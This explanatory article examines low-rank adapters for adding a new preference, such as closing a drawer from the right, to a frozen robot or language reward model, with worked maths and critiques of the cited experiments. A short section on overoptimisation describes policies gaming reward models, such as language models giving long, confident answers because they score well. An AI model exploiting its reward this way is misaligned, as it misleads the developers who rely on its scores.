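# Adding a new objective to a frozen reward model with low-rank adapters

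## Reward models and the cost of retraining them on a few new preferences

Low-rank adaptation of a reward model adds an objective to an AI system that already has one. A reward model is a neural network trained to score a behaviour or a text numerically, in place of a human judge. Developers train a policy, the system that acts or writes, to get high scores from the reward model. Suppose a reward model already scores how well a robot arm closes a drawer, and the robot's owner now also wants the arm to close it from the right. The developers could continue training all the reward model's weights on the owner's new preferences, which is called full fine-tuning. They could also freeze those weights and train a low-rank adapter, a small module whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden tested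 the adapter on simulated and real robots. As far as they know, nobody had adapted a trained robot's behaviour this way before.

Reward models exist because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to score this task from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Their method uses two neural networks. The policy takes an observation and outputs an action. The reward network takes the observation and the action and outputs a number, the predicted reward for that moment. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared.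 The reward network trains on these choices while the policy trains on the reward network's output.

The networks in robot control are small. The reward model in the drawer experiment has three hidden layers of 256 units each, with about 131,000 weights between them, and its input is the state of the robot and its surroundings joined to the action. In language models, the reward model is usually a language model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard construction, in which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) processes the prompt and the response, and a linear layer called the reward head turns its internal representation of the last token into one number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.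 The robot's reward model also gives a score at every time step, while the language reward model scores a whole response once. Because of these differences, a finding about one is only weak evidence about the other.

### From comparisons to scores

Both kinds of reward model learn from preference pairs: two behaviours or two texts, with a label saying which one somebody preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the labels to the scores. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of A and B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

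P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Take scores of 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge prefers A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same answer, since only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

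For a robot, a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. Marta and colleagues use clips of 50 steps, so an average advantage of 0.02 per step produces a difference of 1 and the same 73%. The label covers the whole clip, so the network needs many pairs to learn which of the 50 steps deserved the credit.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log P(preferred item over rejected item).

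With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the item with the higher score and 1.31 if the judge chose the other one. The slope of the loss determines the strength of the correction. It equals the probability the model gave to the item the judge rejected, which is 0.27 when the model agrees with the judge and 0.73 when it doesn't. For a tie, the loss averages the two cases and is lowest when the scores are equal. For a pair with a clear winner, the loss keeps shrinking as the score gap widens but never reaches zero. The loss also contains no term for behaviours outside the pairs. Neither property does much harm when there are plenty of varied comparisons.

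### When a few hundred new pairs arrive

Adding an objective to a working reward model means training it on only a few dozen to a few hundred new preference pairs, and the result has to reflect both the old objective and the new one. Marta and colleagues used 20 to 400 new pairs in their simulated tasks. The original reward model for closing a drawer was trained on 5,000 comparisons, and the ones for pressing a button on 20,000.

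A program that applied a known reward function made those comparisons, but the proportions are realistic enough. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, 200 comparisons take 10 to 17 minutes and 5,000 take four to seven hours, not counting the time to run a robot and record the clips. An owner who prefers drawers to be closed with the right hand might be willing to make 200 comparisons.

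For a language model, the new pairs would probably be too few to train a second reward model from scratch alongside the old one. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their reward models barely improved on chance, whatever their size, and that training on the same data four times instead of once didn't help. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that adapt to individual users. Each user supplies only a few comparisons, so a separate reward model per user overfits, while one shared model misses what distinguishes the users. The 2,000 figure doesn't apply to robots, where Marta and colleagues trained the original reward models for their simulated walking and running tasks on 500 comparisons each. But a robot's reward model trained on the style pairs alone would still lack most of what the old model learned about drawers from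 the 5,000 earlier comparisons. The developers therefore have a good reason to start from the model that already works, and the obvious next step is to keep training it.

Marta and colleagues use Drawer-Close, a simulated robot-arm task from the Meta-World benchmarks, to show what can go wrong when a reward model is retrained on a few new preferences. They first trained a reward model and a policy until the arm could close the drawer. They then fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 synthetic preference pairs that favoured closing the drawer from the right over closing it from the left. They sampled state–action pairs (a situation together with the action taken in it) from the original policy, plotted them on a two-dimensional map, and coloured each point by its reward. After full fine-tuning, only a narrow region of the map still scored high.

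Some of that loss is intended, since approaching the drawer from the left should now score lower, but the loss spread too far. A policy trained on the fine-tuned model learns to prioritize avoiding the left side over closing the drawer. For example, the robot might push against the table from the right. The map is only an illustration. It covers one task and comes from t-SNE, a projection that places similar points close together but distorts areas, so the areas can't be read as percentages. The separate measurements of returns are stronger evidence.

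Marta and colleagues use the term catastrophic reward forgetting for the severe loss of the original scoring after a reward model trains on a few new preferences. This loss is unsurprising given the training objective. If the drawer closes in both clips of a pair, the label carries information about the side and almost none about closing. The same weights produce the scores for every state, so each update that widens the gap between right and left can also shift the scores of states that appear in none of the new pairs. No term in the objective corrects those shifts. Mixing in the old comparisons would correct them, but Marta and colleagues point out that people who adapt a trained robot may not have those comparisons.

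### Overfitting, forgetting and overoptimisation

Marta and colleagues attribute the drawer failure to the reward model overfitting to the new preferences. Overfitting may well be part of the cause, but it is a separate fault from forgetting, and both are often confused with a third fault, overoptimisation.

A reward model overfits when its fit to the training pairs keeps improving while its predictions on fresh pairs of the same kind get worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a small example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and prefer option 1 about 730 times, so the loss is lowest when the gap between the two predicted rewards is about 1, the true gap. They compare option 1 with option 3 only once. Whichever option wins, widening the gap in its favor always lowers the loss on that comparison,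 so training to the end would drive the gap to infinity. Option 3 wins with probability 0.27, and its predicted reward would then end up infinitely higher than that of option 1, the best option.

In practice, a reward model is a neural network rather than a table of three numbers, and its training stops after a finite number of steps. According to Lambert, the usual precaution with language reward models is to train on the data only once. But a few hundred pairs include at most one comparison for many kinds of behaviour, and some of the labels will be wrong. In simulations by Marta and colleagues, the error rate was about 10%, which would give around 20 wrong labels in a set of 200.

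Forgetting means that a reward model gets worse at its old scoring task after training on new pairs, and only testing on the old task reveals it. It can happen without overfitting. A fine-tuned drawer model could predict the owner's choice between left and right perfectly on fresh clips and yet no longer be able to tell an open drawer from a closed one. *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends a reward model for generated images to the output of newer generators, adds a safeguard to the training because direct fine-tuning may erase what the model had learned before.

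How much a model forgets can depend heavily on the order of training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports on language models trained for one objective and then another with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measures forgetting by the reward margin, the gap between preferred and rejected answers in the score that the policy implies. Training for helpfulness after harmlessness cut the harmlessness margin from 0.925 to 0.707, a loss of 24%. In the opposite order, the helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 69%. Forgetting was partial in both cases, as accuracy on the older objective stayed above the neutral baseline, at 61.4% for harmlessness and 55.4% for helpfulness.

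Training a model to higher accuracy on the new task can also make forgetting worse. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures forgetting as the drop in scores on earlier benchmarks. In its experiments, language models fine-tuned on example answers kept some of their earlier abilities at first, but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task became high. Both results are for policies, so they make forgetting in a language reward model plausible but don't measure it.

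Overoptimisation happens later, when a policy trains against the reward model and its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Because observing this requires a stand-in for true quality, Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, called the gold reward, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy does get better at obtaining the score, but the score only approximates the goal. Language models that give long, confident answers because these score well are a familiar example.

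A policy can overoptimise a reward model even when the reward model has forgotten nothing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations that repeat the cycle of collecting preferences, training the reward model and training the policy. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

The faults can also make each other worse. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, a policy that maximises the overfitted scores has a 27% chance of settling on option 3, whose true reward is zero. In Drawer-Close, the reward model was damaged before any policy trained on it. Stopping the policy's training early is a sensible precaution against overoptimisation, but it would not help that robot much, because the reward model no longer rewards it enough for closing the drawer.

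## What a low-rank adapter changes in a frozen reward model

Unlike full fine-tuning, a low-rank adapter leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and adds a correction to the output of individual layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* as a way to adapt large language models with fewer computing resources. Marta and colleagues used its equations almost unchanged for the robot's reward model.

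### The adapted layer

A layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W₀. Full fine-tuning changes the matrix to W₀ + ΔW, and every entry of ΔW is free to take any value. Low-rank adaptation freezes W₀ and restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a layer with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and a rank r of 16, A has 16 rows and 256 columns, and B has 256 rows and 16 columns. Putting BA in place of ΔW, with a scale factor in front, gives the output of the adapted layer:

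h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

In the second term, A first turns the 256 inputs into 16 numbers, and B then turns those 16 into 256 new numbers. The layer multiplies these by the adapter weight α/r and adds them entry by entry to the frozen part, W₀x. In the robot's reward model, each frozen hidden layer has its own A and B.

The developers choose the constant α. BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so dividing by r turns it into an average. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the expected first change is therefore the same at every rank, and developers can try another rank without searching for a new learning rate. Marta and colleagues set both α and r to 16, which makes the adapter weight 1.

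Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros. BA is then zero too, so the adapted reward model starts with exactly the old scores. Two zero matrices would also reproduce the old scores, but they would never learn anything. To see why, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output h. The slopes for the two matrices are

- for B: (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

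where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The slope for B contains A, and the slope for A contains B. If both matrices are zero, both slopes are zero and training can't leave the starting point, which Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, identify as a saddle point. With a random A, B starts to change at the first step, and A follows once B has moved away from zero.

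With a random B and a zero A, the model would also start from its old scores. In experiments on language models, Hayou and colleagues found that this arrangement did worse on average, probably because it requires smaller learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) examines starting both matrices at nonzero values, which makes training more robust when the learning rate is too low. This adds noise to the pre-trained weights at the start, but fine-tuning corrected it in the paper's experiments.

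Starting B at zero is also useful for a reward model because, in Marta and colleagues' procedure, the policy trains on the adapted model while the new preferences are still coming in. The policy gets the old reward until the first update, and any later departure from the old scores comes from the preferences. If both matrices started with random values, the policy would train on a slightly wrong reward before anyone had expressed a preference.

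### Size, merging and removal

An adapter of rank r has r × (inputs + outputs) trainable weights (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), while the full matrix has inputs × outputs. In a square layer, the adapter's share is therefore 2r divided by the width, so at a fixed rank it shrinks as layers get wider.

| Layer (outputs × inputs) | Frozen weights | Rank | Adapter weights | Share |
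|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256, robot reward model | 65,536 | 16 | 8,192 | 12.5% |
| 4096 × 4096, large language model | 16,777,216 | 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 1 × 256, reward head | 256 | 1 | 257 | 100.4% |

Low-rank adapters appeal to people training language models mainly because they save memory and storage. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The same equation works when the language model serves as a reward model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds adapters to reward models built from language models and reports that adapters are usually under 1% of the original model's size.

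The robot's reward model is too small for an adapter to save much memory or computation. Its hidden layers have 131,000 weights, which take up half a megabyte, and any laptop can retrain them all. Marta and colleagues use the adapter to protect the old reward, and they argue that training fewer weights lowers the risk of overfitting.

Having few trainable weights may lower the risk of overfitting, but it can't remove that risk on its own. The adapters on the two 256×256 layers have 16,384 weights in total, or about 82 for each of 200 preference pairs. A label that picks one of two clips carries at most one bit of information, and Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, the adapters would have far more capacity than they need to memorise all 200 labels, including the wrong ones.

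After training, developers can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W₀. The merged layer has the same shape as the original and runs just as fast. Subtracting (α/r)BA restores W₀, apart from rounding errors. If developers keep W₀ and the adapter separate instead, they can recover the original layer by switching the adapter off, and they can change the adapter weight later.

Marta and colleagues consider the lack of extra running time especially useful for control tasks. This seems to matter less than they suggest, because a slower reward model would only lengthen training. A robot at work runs its policy without the reward model, and in their tests they moved only the finished policy to the real robots.

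### Frozen weights and changing scores

The developers can always get the old reward model back, but the adapted one may still score any behaviour differently. A made-up version of the drawer task with two inputs is enough to show it. Let p be the progress of the drawer, from 0 for open to 1 for closed, and let s be 1 if the arm works from the right and 0 if it works from the left. The old reward is 3p. An adapter trained on the owner's preferences adds 2s. In the notation of the adapted layer, with x = (p, s) and an adapter weight of 1,

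W₀ = [3 0], A = [0 1], B = [2], so BA = [0 2].

In case X, the arm closes the drawer completely from the left (p = 1, s = 0). In case Y, it closes the drawer halfway from the right (p = 0.5, s = 1).

| | Old score | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|
| X: closed, from the left | 3 | 3 |
| Y: half closed, from the right | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The adapter reverses the order of X and Y without changing either entry of W₀. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a judge prefers X to Y falls from 82% to 38%.

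With an adapter weight w, Y scores 1.5 + 2w, so it overtakes X once w exceeds 0.75. Developers who find the flip unacceptable could reduce the weight to 0.5 after training. Y would then score 2.5 and X would still score 3. Of two fully closed drawers, the one closed from the right would still score 1 point higher. Choosing a smaller α before training may not have the same effect, because A and B can grow during training to make up for it. Hu and colleagues note that, with the optimiser they used, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate.

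Whether the flip is a fault depends on how much the owner cares about the side. A drawer fully closed from the right still gets the highest score, 5, and more progress from a given side always earns a higher score. A policy that can meet both objectives therefore has no reason to leave the drawer half open. The new order matters when the robot can't meet both, for instance because something blocks the right side.

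A different adapter of the same size does far more damage. If training arrived at A = [−1.5 1] with the same B, the product would be BA = [−3 2] and the adapted score would be 3p − 3p + 2s = 2s. The score would no longer depend on progress, so an open drawer and a closed one would score the same. This is complete catastrophic reward forgetting, and the equation allows it even though the original weights are unchanged.

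In a real reward model, the correction in a given layer vanishes only for inputs with Ax = 0. If the layer takes 256 features and the adapter has rank 16, these inputs form a 240-dimensional subspace. Hardly any input will lie exactly in that subspace, so the adapter can shift the score of practically every state, including states unlike any in the new pairs.

Freezing a reward model's weights guarantees only that the old model can be recovered. Marta and colleagues therefore infer too much when they write that their method leaves the original weights unchanged and "thus" mitigates forgetting. After adaptation in Drawer-Close, they measured an EPIC distance of 0.216 between the old and adapted rewards. EPIC ignores differences between reward functions that can't change the best policy, so the distance would be zero if those were the only differences. The owner wanted some change, but finding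 out how much of it worsened the scoring of drawer closing requires measuring the adapted model's behaviour.

### What the rank limits

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For any input x, BAx is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, with the r entries of Ax as the weights. At rank one, the adapter can change a layer's output only along a single line, by an amount that depends on one weighted sum of the inputs.

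An adapter's rank doesn't limit the size of its update. Multiplying B by 100 makes the update 100 times larger without changing its rank. Hu and colleagues compared updates of different ranks in GPT-3. In one matrix halfway up the network, the update from a rank-4 adapter had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 6.91, almost twice the 3.57 from a rank-64 adapter. The frozen matrix had a norm of 61.95. The rank-4 update was concentrated on directions that were already present but weak in the frozen matrix, and it amplified them about twentyfold. These measurements come from one matrix in one language model, trained on a text task rather than on preferences, but they show that an update's size doesn't have to grow with its rank.

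The rank limit has no effect in the last layer. A reward head has one output, so its weight matrix is a single row, and any change to it has a rank of at most one. A rank-one adapter on the head can therefore make any change that full fine-tuning of the head could make, but it needs 257 weights instead of 256. The drawer example has only one layer with one output, so the rank limit could not stop its adapter from erasing the old reward.

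The rank limit restricts the adapter only in the hidden layers, which have many outputs. A rank-16 adapter there confines the change in a layer's 256 outputs to 16 directions. But the ranks of adapters in successive layers add up. Zeng and Lee (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that, in a network without non-linear functions, rank-16 adapters in three layers can together make the same change to the whole network as one rank-48 adapter.

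Their main theorem covers fully connected networks with the usual non-linear functions, the same broad type as the robot's reward model. Under mild assumptions, adapters can turn a frozen network into any smaller target network if the rank is at least

width of the frozen network × (depth of the target ÷ depth of the frozen network).

The bias terms, which a layer adds to its outputs, must also be trainable. For a frozen network with three layers of width 256 and a one-layer target, the threshold rank is 86. At that rank, the adapted network could compute anything a one-layer network of the same width can, regardless of what it computed before. Zeng and Lee show that suitable adapters exist, but not that training would find them, and a particular target may need a much lower rank than the theorem's threshold. Marta and colleagues' model uses a rank of 16, well below 86, so some restriction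 probably remains. Experiments would be needed to tell whether it is the restriction that matters for the old reward.

### The argument from intrinsic dimension

Marta and colleagues justify the low rank by citing work on intrinsic dimensionality, which they read as showing that adjusting a trained reward model to human preferences takes "only a small number of parameters". They also conclude from their map of the drawer task that the preferences people express about a robot often concern a small region of its possible states and actions. A compact correction to the reward should then be enough.

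The result comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which training reaches a satisfactory solution. To estimate it, they froze a pre-trained model's parameters θ₀ and trained a short list of d new numbers, θ_d, which a fixed random projection P spreads over the whole network:

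θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d).

They trained with many values of d to find the smallest one that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the threshold is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed only about 200 trained numbers to learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 to tell whether two questions mean the same thing.

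These figures come from language models that classify sentences. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested no reward models, although Marta and colleagues cite their study as work on the intrinsic dimensionality of reward models. The findings plausibly carry over to a reward model built from a large language model. The case is weaker for the robot's drawer reward model, because intrinsic dimension tended to be lower in larger models and kept falling during pre-training. The drawer model is more than a thousand times smaller than RoBERTa-Large and had learned from only 5,000 comparisons on a single task.

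A small number of parameters also doesn't imply a low rank. The random projection spreads each of its 200 numbers over the whole network, so the resulting change to a weight matrix will generally have full rank. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a model that can be adapted with few parameters can also be adapted with low-rank changes, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, with adapters on two of the matrices in each layer, rank one scored 73.4% on translating questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They didn't expect a small rank to work for every task, and thought retraining the whole model could well do better if the new task were in a language the model had never seen in pre-training. Marta and colleagues likewise warn that adapters may not be enough when a model has to change a lot.

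The size of the region a preference affects on the map doesn't determine the rank of the correction it needs. A preference about one corner of the table may need a complicated correction there and none elsewhere, while a preference for the right-hand side affects half the table and needs only a single direction. For the drawer, low rank looks like a reasonable guess mainly because the owner's wish is simple. Marta and colleagues' trials with several ranks are better evidence for the choice than the analogy with language models.

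The 90% criterion measures success on the new task, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did not test how well the model still performed on anything else. Even if their result carried over perfectly, it would give a reason to expect that a small adapter can learn to favour the right-hand side, but not that it will leave the reward for closing the drawer intact. In the two-input example, one direction was enough to cancel that reward.

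## Collecting the preferences and training the adapter

The two adapters in the drawer example were the same size, but one only added a preference for the right-hand side, while the other also cancelled the reward for closing the drawer. The clips people compare and the criteria they judge them by largely determine which kind of adapter a developer gets.

### The training loop

Marta and colleagues train the adapter and the policy together. Their algorithm needs a finished reward model, a policy and a reinforcement learning method to train the policy. They used soft actor-critic, a common method in robotics, as part of PEBBLE, an existing system for learning from preferences. After attaching the adapters, the algorithm repeats four steps:

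1. The policy acts in the simulator. The algorithm stores each state, the action taken, the next state and the reward from the adapted model.
2. At short intervals, soft actor-critic updates the policy on this stored experience.
3. At longer intervals, the algorithm cuts clips from the current policy's behaviour, forms pairs and collects a label for each pair.
4. The new labels join the earlier ones, and training on all of them adjusts only A and B.

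The stored rewards go out of date whenever A and B change. PEBBLE deals with this by rescoring the old experience with the updated reward model, a step that Marta and colleagues leave out of their pseudo-code.

The researchers trained each policy from scratch, although they write that the method can also start from a trained one. This is probably the harder test of the reward model, because a new policy has to learn the task from the adapted scores. A policy that can already close the drawer might keep closing it for a while even if the reward were damaged.

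Every simulated task uses the same network size, rank-16 adapters and 50-step clips, but other settings differ between the arm and the walking and running robots.

| | Walking and running | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| New labels in total | 20 to 100 | 200 or 400 |
| Share of the labels collected per update | 1/10 | 1/80 |
| Simulator steps between updates | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Training passes per update | 50 | 10 |

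With 400 labels for the arm, this means five new labels every 5,000 steps until they run out after about 400,000 steps. For Spot, the four-legged robot in the real-world tests, Marta and colleagues collected ten labels every 20,000 steps until they had 100. Collection therefore ended after about 200,000 of the policy's million training steps, and the policy presumably trained on an unchanging reward model for the remaining 800,000.

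Fifty passes is far more than the single pass that Lambert describes as usual for language reward models. The batch size is 128, so all the labels for a walking robot fit into one batch and each pass updates the adapter only once. A single pass would leave B close to zero. However, the extra passes also give the adapter more time to fit the incorrect labels.

Marta and colleagues chose the pairs by ensemble disagreement. Several reward models predict the winner of each candidate pair, and the labeller sees the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This is meant to avoid labelling pairs whose winner the models can already predict. It may not work in the first round with adapters, because if the ensemble members share one frozen model and every B starts at zero, their predictions are identical and the first choice of pairs is effectively random. Marta and colleagues don't specify how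 they built the ensemble.

### What the labeller judges

In the simulated tasks, a program added up a known reward over each clip and preferred the clip with the higher total, with an error rate of about 10%. A program also labelled the clips for the two real robots. Marta and colleagues report that labelling these clips themselves made no difference they could observe, but they give no figures and didn't recruit outside users.

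For the walking and running robots, the style reward increases linearly with the height of the body or head. For the arm, it is a penalty that grows as the arm moves further left and is zero anywhere on the right.

It is less clear whether the program judged the clips by style alone. In the main text, Marta and colleagues describe the style reward as an additional objective "used to label the new queries", which suggests style alone. In the appendix, they write that the labelling reward is "the sum of both components", meaning the original reward and the style reward. In the next sentence, they make this less clear by describing the preferences as based on total reward "in relation to the environmental reward". The statement about the sum is the most specific of the three, so the new labels probably reflected both the old objective and the new one.

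This matters because the labels determine what the adapter has to learn. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward T, and the pairs are numerous and varied. The loss is then lowest when the adapted reward equals T, apart from a constant. The frozen model already supplies the old reward, so the adapter has to change the output by

T − old reward.

If the labels reflect the sum of the old reward and the style reward, T is that sum, and the adapter only has to add the style reward. If they reflect style alone, the adapter also has to subtract the old reward. In the drawer example, with 3p for the drawer's progress and 2s for the right-hand side, labels based on the sum lead to an adapter that adds 2s. Labels based on style alone lead to one that adds 2s − 3p, which is the adapter that made an open drawer score the same as a closed one.

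Three pairs of clips show where the pressure comes from. The percentages are the probability of preferring the first clip.

| Pair | Old reward model | Judge of the sum | Judge of style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed from the left, or left open from the left | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Closed from the right, or closed from the left | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Closed from the left, or half closed from the right | 82% | 38% | 12% |

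When the arm works from the left in both clips but closes the drawer in only one, a judge of style has no reason to prefer either clip. The labels split evenly, and training lowers the loss by shrinking the gap between the two scores, both in full fine-tuning and with an adapter. When the drawer ends up closed in both clips, the two judges agree, and the label doesn't affect the reward for closing.

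Style-only labels are therefore fairly safe if both clips in every pair do equally well at the original task, because they then neither protect the old reward nor train the adapter to remove it. In Marta and colleagues' experiments, the policies started from scratch, so many early pairs probably showed one robot getting further with the task than the other. Style-only labels on those pairs would have damaged the old reward.

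An owner asked which clip they prefer would probably weigh both the task and the style, so labels based on the sum are a reasonable imitation. These labels make the test easier than it appears, because they repeat part of the old objective. If every method trained on the same kind of labels, this gives the adapter no unfair advantage over full fine-tuning. But the results can't show how well an adapter preserves the old reward when the labels leave it out.

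It is also unclear how much the style penalty affected the labels. In Drawer-Close, the original reward adds up to more than 4,000 over an episode for the best policies, while the average style penalty in the reported results never exceeds 126. Marta and colleagues don't mention rescaling either reward before adding them. Without rescaling, the label would usually go to the robot that had made more progress with the drawer, and the style penalty would decide only close cases. The forgetting they saw after full fine-tuning would then be more likely to come from the small number of labels, the errors in them or the training settings than from labels that ignored the original task.

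### How much the rank matters

Marta and colleagues tried ranks of 2, 8, 16 and 32 in Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose new objective was to hold its head high. Averaged over five training runs per rank, the style adaptation changed little with rank, and the adapter was competitive with the other methods at every rank. They report these results only as training curves, so small differences would be hard to detect.

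The rank doesn't need careful tuning for a simple preference in a task like this one. This is unsurprising, because the style reward depends on a single height, so a correction with two directions per layer may well be enough. The result gives little guidance for a preference that combines several features, such as closing the drawer slowly when someone is near and quickly otherwise. Marta and colleagues expect the best rank to depend on the environment and the complexity of the reward. They also didn't repeat the trial on the drawer task, their main example of forgetting.

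The trial may have changed the adapter weight, α/r, as well as the rank. Marta and colleagues write that they set α to match the initial value of r and didn't adjust it further. If α stayed at 16, the weight was 8 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 32, but if α followed the rank, the weight was always 1. This could matter because, in a separate Cheetah trial, the adapter weight shifted the balance between the original and the new reward.

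### Two meanings of "LoRA reward model"

For language models, "LoRA reward model" usually refers to a different procedure from the one for the drawer. Developers freeze a plain language model and train adapters to turn it into a reward model, normally along with a new reward head. Because the language model has never scored anything, there is no existing reward that the training could damage. In Marta and colleagues' procedure, the frozen network is already a working reward model, and the adapter changes its scores.

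Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) report an early and thorough test of the language-model procedure in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They attached adapters to the attention layers, which let a language model relate each word to the others, and trained them on preference pairs. They say they trained only the adapters, and they don't describe a reward head. With rank-4 adapters on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 78.7% of harmlessness test pairs, compared with 76.6% after full fine-tuning. The figures were 79.7% and 78.7% for summaries, and 82.2% and 83.2% for helpfulness. The adapters had less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. On the smallest model, they did slightly worse than full fine-tuning.

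These results are good evidence that an adapter can learn a reward about as well as full fine-tuning, at least with plenty of data. The harmlessness set contains 42,000 comparisons, the summary set 92,000 and the helpfulness set more than 380,000. The results don't measure forgetting, because the frozen language model had no earlier reward to lose.

Work that starts from a finished language reward model is closer to the drawer problem. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a general reward model to be adapted later to particular tasks. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without any labels, and then learns from general-purpose comparisons to predict which of two responses is better. They then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons about summaries or harmlessness. With 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared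 with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000.

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. A model without the unlabelled first stage reached 56.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 71.6% when the first stage used general text that included summaries, but only to 67.4% when they removed the summaries from that text.

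The GRAM experiment supports starting from a finished reward model, but it isn't evidence for freezing one. Wang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the model, and they mention neither low-rank adapters nor frozen weights for this step. They also used the same learning rate, 0.00001, as when they first trained it on comparisons. They most likely updated all the weights. They tested each adapted model only on its new task, so the experiment can't show how much of its general scoring ability each one kept.

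### Settings for a language reward model

A developer adding an adapter to an already trained language reward model has to infer the settings from these related experiments. Thinking Machines gives the most detailed advice on training adapters, based on language models trained on example answers or by reinforcement learning, but it did not train a reward model in any of its tests.

The first decision is which layers to adapt. Hu and colleagues recommended the attention layers, and Sidahmed and colleagues followed that practice. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone learn less well than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and hold most of the weights. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the gap, because on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attention adapters with 250 million weights did worse than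 feed-forward adapters with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. Adapting the feed-forward layers, or all layers, is therefore the better starting point for learning the new objective. This choice also matches the robot's reward model more closely, since that model consists entirely of feed-forward layers. Thinking Machines didn't test whether adapting fewer layers better preserves the old scores.

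Freezing the reward head looks like the safer default. Marta and colleagues placed adapters only on the hidden layers, which suggests that they left the final layer of their robot's reward model unchanged. The head of a large language reward model might have 4,096 weights. With 200 preference pairs, those weights alone could almost always fit every label, right or wrong, because 200 conditions rarely conflict when there are 4,096 numbers to adjust. Freezing the head prevents it from fitting the labels this way, although the adapters can still memorise them and overfit. It also lets the developer recover the old model by switching off the adapter. Neither Thinking Machines nor Sidahmed and colleagues compared a frozen head with a trained one. GRAM has no reward head because it uses the probabilities of the letters A and B as its score.

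Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 language models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning. Its preliminary estimate for runs of fewer than about 100 updates is 15 times the full fine-tuning rate. Learning is slow at first because B starts at zero, and a short run spends much of its time in that phase. Adding a style to a reward model would often be a short run. For example, 300 pairs in batches of 32 give about ten updates per pass.

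Sidahmed and colleagues' results for reward models are less regular. The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00001 for both harmlessness and summaries, while the best rate for adapters was 20 times higher for harmlessness (0.0002) and 10 times higher for summaries (0.0001). For helpfulness, the ratio was not stable, and on the smallest model the best rate for the adapter was one-tenth of the best rate for full fine-tuning. Ten times the full fine-tuning rate is a reasonable place to begin a search, but the best rate may differ.

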